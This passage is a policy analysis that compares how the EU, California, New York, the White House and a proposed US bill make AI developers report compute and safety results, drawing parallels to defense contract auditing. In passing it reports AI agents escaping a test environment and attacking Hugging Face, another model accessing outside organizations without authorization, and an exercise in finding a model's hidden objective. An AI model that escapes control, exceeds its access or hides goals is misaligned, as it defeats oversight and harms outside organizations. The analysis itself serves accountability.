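Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. DCAA's history supports the critics' concern, because its auditors gave way to officials in their own department who wanted a contract signed. An administration that wants American companies to lead in AI may be just as impatient with a tester that finds a problem. Nothing public shows that the White House has changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell if it had, because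 the center publishes nothing.

### Who audits the auditor

None of these auditors is independent in every respect:

| | DCAA | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Pentagon | METR, apart from OpenAI's free model access | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | The federal government |
| Who chooses the scope | The law, contracting officers and DCAA | OpenAI set the dates, and both agreed on the questions | No settled standard | The center, for models it can get |
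| Who can publish | Reports go to contracting officers | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | No settled standard | The center, which has stopped |
| Who checks the auditor | The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO | No official body | No official body | Congress can ask questions |

Public funding did not protect DCAA's independence in 2009, although it looks safer than the way Accenture is paid. DCAA's managers wanted to please the contracting officers who used the agency's reports. An auditor's independence therefore depends on who can reward or punish it, whether through fees or in other ways.

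DCAA is the only one of the four with an established system for outsiders to check its work, and that system was slow. GAO exposed the problems by comparing DCAA's opinions with the evidence in its files. The same check would work on AI evaluators only if they kept their prompts, results and drafts and let someone inspect them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI evaluators, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. They also want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and to work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop for a lenient evaluator. People who move between evaluators and developers would have to wait before starting the new job.

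An oversight body could also test evaluators directly, which GAO could not easily do with DCAA. Goyal and colleagues mention an exercise in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. An oversight body could give every evaluator 20 models, ten of them with a planted flaw, and publish how many flaws each evaluator found and how many sound models it wrongly flagged. Evaluators might guess they were being tested and try harder than usual, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator would have to choose one with a published record of missing flaws.

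## What must AI developers tell governments now, and what does a false answer cost them?

A developer that sells its models in Europe must record how much compute it used and its test results, and give those records to the European Commission on request. A misleading answer can cost it 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. California requires large developers to publish safety reports and can fine them up to $1 million for a false one. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US government has only a voluntary agreement with six companies, though Congress is considering a bill. None of these rules requires a company officer to certify a compute figure or test result the way a defense contractor certifies its costs.

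### The European Union

The AI Act generally requires a company that offers a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model's training process, compute, energy use and test results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see this documentation. The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the company learns that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

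When the Commission sends a formal request, someone with legal authority to represent the company must answer. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. TINA's certificate covers much the same faults, but under the Commission's rules no officer has to declare personally that the records are complete.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, lists the powers the Commission gained that day. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a violation, and impose fines. An evaluation can include access to source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry it out. It can also evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*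 (Stan, 2026). The AI Omnibus amendment has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

The maximum fine for a false answer is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with revenue above €500 million. The Commission can impose it for negligence as well as intent, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. A company that took care but made an honest mistake owes nothing, though under TINA a contractor in the same position must still repay an overcharge. The Pentagon's contracting officers had no such penalty for a contractor that left a known fault in its estimating system for years.

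### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about how they assess and reduce it. Some accounts date the requests to September because the Commission confirmed them on September 1. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

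On October 14, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews story, links the requests to two incidents from the summer, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had first looked at documents the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient.

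This sequence shows why a legal right to information matters. METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the same attack, whereas the AI Office could follow an inadequate voluntary answer with a formal request. A misleading reply to that request can lead to a fine.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, perhaps partly because its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies as of November 24. No public report of a fine had appeared by early December.

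The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. It does not pay them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

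The law forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, but only from a large developer. The law doesn't require an officer to sign the reports, and no state auditor routinely checks them against the company's records.

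SB 53 uses a compute threshold but does not require developers to report their compute. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its first large model but leaves out some of the work and counts only 9 × 10^25. It files nothing, so there is no false statement for the attorney general to find. The state would have to suspect that the model was over the threshold, then prove it. Europe's notification rule has a similar gap just below 10^25, but the Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for its compute figure.

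If Kaplan's figures are right, the threshold also spares Anthropic from publishing reports on most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

California's incident rule is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues explain that it centers on death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation and injured nobody.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can sue over a missing or false report and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.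 Like California, New York relies on published reports and has no program of routine inspections.

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Regulating the Frontier* argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write today's safety techniques into law, but a weaker reason to leave out inspections, because a state can check whether a developer's report is true without telling the developer how to build its models.

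### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

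The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

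These dates cover hiring and planning, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, receive the first report two years later, and still keep its promise.

The Accord creates no new legal duties. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely told investors or customers it had complied might still face a claim under other laws.

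In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) criticizes the Accord for not defining who may audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task, and advertise the favorable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties, and accreditation where appropriate.

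Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers under such rules. That is a reason to be skeptical about how much accreditation would improve an audit, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined. Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers, which a purely self-interested argument would be unlikely to include.

### The FRONTIER Act

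The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, whose cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has three levels of duties:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Report on each new frontier model, report incidents |
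| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

The yearly audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework. A very large developer also needs an outside opinion on whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would give that opinion at least every six months.

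Some of the bill's details would have prevented problems that GAO found at DCAA. The licensed organization sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't see a private draft first and negotiate to have findings removed. The report must describe any important limits on the organization's access, whereas DCAA's managers told auditors reviewing the satellite launch proposal not to hold missing information against the contractor. A developer may pay for the yearly audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

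The auditors would have access to records, staff and systems. Government officials could read the organization's full assessment and the evidence behind it, and could order another assessment to check the findings. But while DCAA can inspect a contractor's files itself, the bill's audit provisions give officials no general right to inspect a developer's.

Under the bill, the lead assessor would have to certify that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, although the assessor learns most of the facts from the company. The company's chief executive is better placed to know what is missing but would certify nothing in the report on a new model. The bill would also shield licensed organizations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their willful misconduct. An organization that did a careless assessment would mainly risk losing its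 license.

A developer would have to list every assessment of catastrophic risk it conducted under its framework, with the results. This requirement would catch the developer in the earlier example, who ran 20 tests and reported the 12 most reassuring, provided all 20 were part of its framework. But the report does not have to give the model's compute or cost, and the ban on false statements covers only subjects the report must include.

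The ban is also weaker than California's in that it applies only to a developer that "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. SB 53 doesn't include that word, so California can pursue a developer whose statement was unreasonable even if nobody knew it was false. The bill containing the ban is stricter about the responses that very large developers send the government after each assessment. A material omission in those responses can bring a fine without proof of knowledge.

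In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article in a magazine for accountants, Germer (2026) objects that oversight would begin too late because the bill requires neither records made as events happen nor truly independent verification. The bill's text supports the first objection. Developers would have to keep their audit reports and whatever they redact for at least five years. But the recordkeeping provisions do not require them to log each training job or test as it happens, so an auditor who asks for such logs could find that the company never made any.

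The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a separate fine of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. The summary lists no section on whistleblowers, although an earlier draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections.

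The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would face outside audits and higher fines, but California would lose its power to punish careless statements. The incident rule would be broader, covering any loss of control over a frontier model even without an injury. That rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the model involved was above the compute threshold.

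Under the bill, officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. They would have to consider advances in efficiency, though these would normally be a reason to lower it.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's chances of passing are unclear. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

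Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no license under that draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary issue an order first, which the developer could then challenge. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

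### False statements to investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it came under the Securities Act of 1933. The Act makes a company liable to investors if its registration statement misstates a material fact or leaves out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

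The company's top executives and a majority of its directors must sign the statement. They can also be personally liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a reason to question the staff who supplied the figures.

Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $50 each and leaves out a failed safety test that investors would have wanted to know about. The news comes out, the shares fall to $40, and the original buyers sue while still holding them:

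100 million × ($50 − $40) = $1 billion

If the company proves that $4 of the fall came from a general decline in technology shares, the amount it owes falls to $600 million, which is still 600 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

The law protects statements of opinion more than statements of fact. Even if Cotra is right that Anthropic has already met the threshold it told investors it "may imminently meet", that alone would not make the statement false. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion. If a developer's own measurements showed that it had passed such a threshold months earlier, the word "may" could be misleading.

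Securities law also gives a company a reason to describe its risks fully, because a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if the danger materializes. The same company may prefer to sound reassuring in a safety report.

Executives who knowingly deceive investors face fines and prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But these rules protect investors, so a hospital that loses its network to a criminal using a developer's model can't recover anything under them. A developer's compute figure may also not matter enough to investors to count as material. The rules on registration statements don't apply to a company that raises money privately, though it can still be liable for fraud.

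### How the rules compare with TINA

The table sets out what each regime provides. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| | Certificate | Records | Who can inspect | Remedy for honest error | Penalty for knowing falsehood | Whistleblower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TINA | Company representative signs | Cost records | Pentagon auditors | Repayment with interest | Equal to the overpayment, plus False Claims Act damages | Through the False Claims Act |
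| EU AI Act | None | Technical documentation | European Commission | Order to correct | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | None |
| California SB 53 | None | Redacted material, five years | No routine inspection | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Much as in California | No routine inspection | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| White House Accord | None | None stated | Auditor hired by the company | Fixes overseen by the board | None | None |
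| FRONTIER Act | Auditor signs | Audit reports and redacted material | Outside auditors | Court order to comply | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Securities law | Executives and directors sign | Financial records | Outside accountants, SEC | Compensation for investors | Fines and prison | 10 to 30 percent |

Europe's law comes closest to TINA among the AI rules because the government itself can demand records and test the model, but it doesn't require a signed certificate or reward whistleblowers. California's and New York's laws don't do either, and they also lack routine inspections. The Accord has an auditor but no penalty, and its auditor reports to the company's board, while TINA's auditors report to the government.

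Securities law has an entry in nearly every column, but the outside accountants check financial statements, not safety tests or training logs. Moving compute reports into financial filings, as Dean and Larsen propose, would add the signatures and the liability, but someone with technical skills would still have to check the figures.

For an AI regulator, the nearest equivalent to TINA's repayment would be a duty to correct a false report and reconsider any decision that relied on it. For example, a developer that tested the wrong version of a model would have to rerun the test and reconsider the release. The Commission can order a correction, but California's law has no comparable procedure for a developer's good-faith mistakes.

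### A million dollars and 3 percent of revenue

California's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for a leading developer. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of $50 billion, takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million at the price DeepSeek assumed. If a false report had a one-in-ten chance of bringing the maximum fine, the average penalty would be $100,000, and a developer would profit from lying whenever it gained more than that.

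Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, enough to pay for almost 11 of those training runs. At the same one-in-ten odds, the lie would cost $150 million on average. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so the fine for a first offense might be much less than the maximum.

The maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act depends on how courts count violations. If a false report remained on a developer's website for a year and each day counted as a new violation, the maximum would be $365 million. But the bill forbids a developer to "make" a false statement, and a court might decide that the developer made it only once, when it published the report. The maximum would then be $1 million, the same as in California. Congress could settle this by stating that the violation continues until the developer publishes a correction, which would also give a dishonest developer a reason to correct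 the report sooner.
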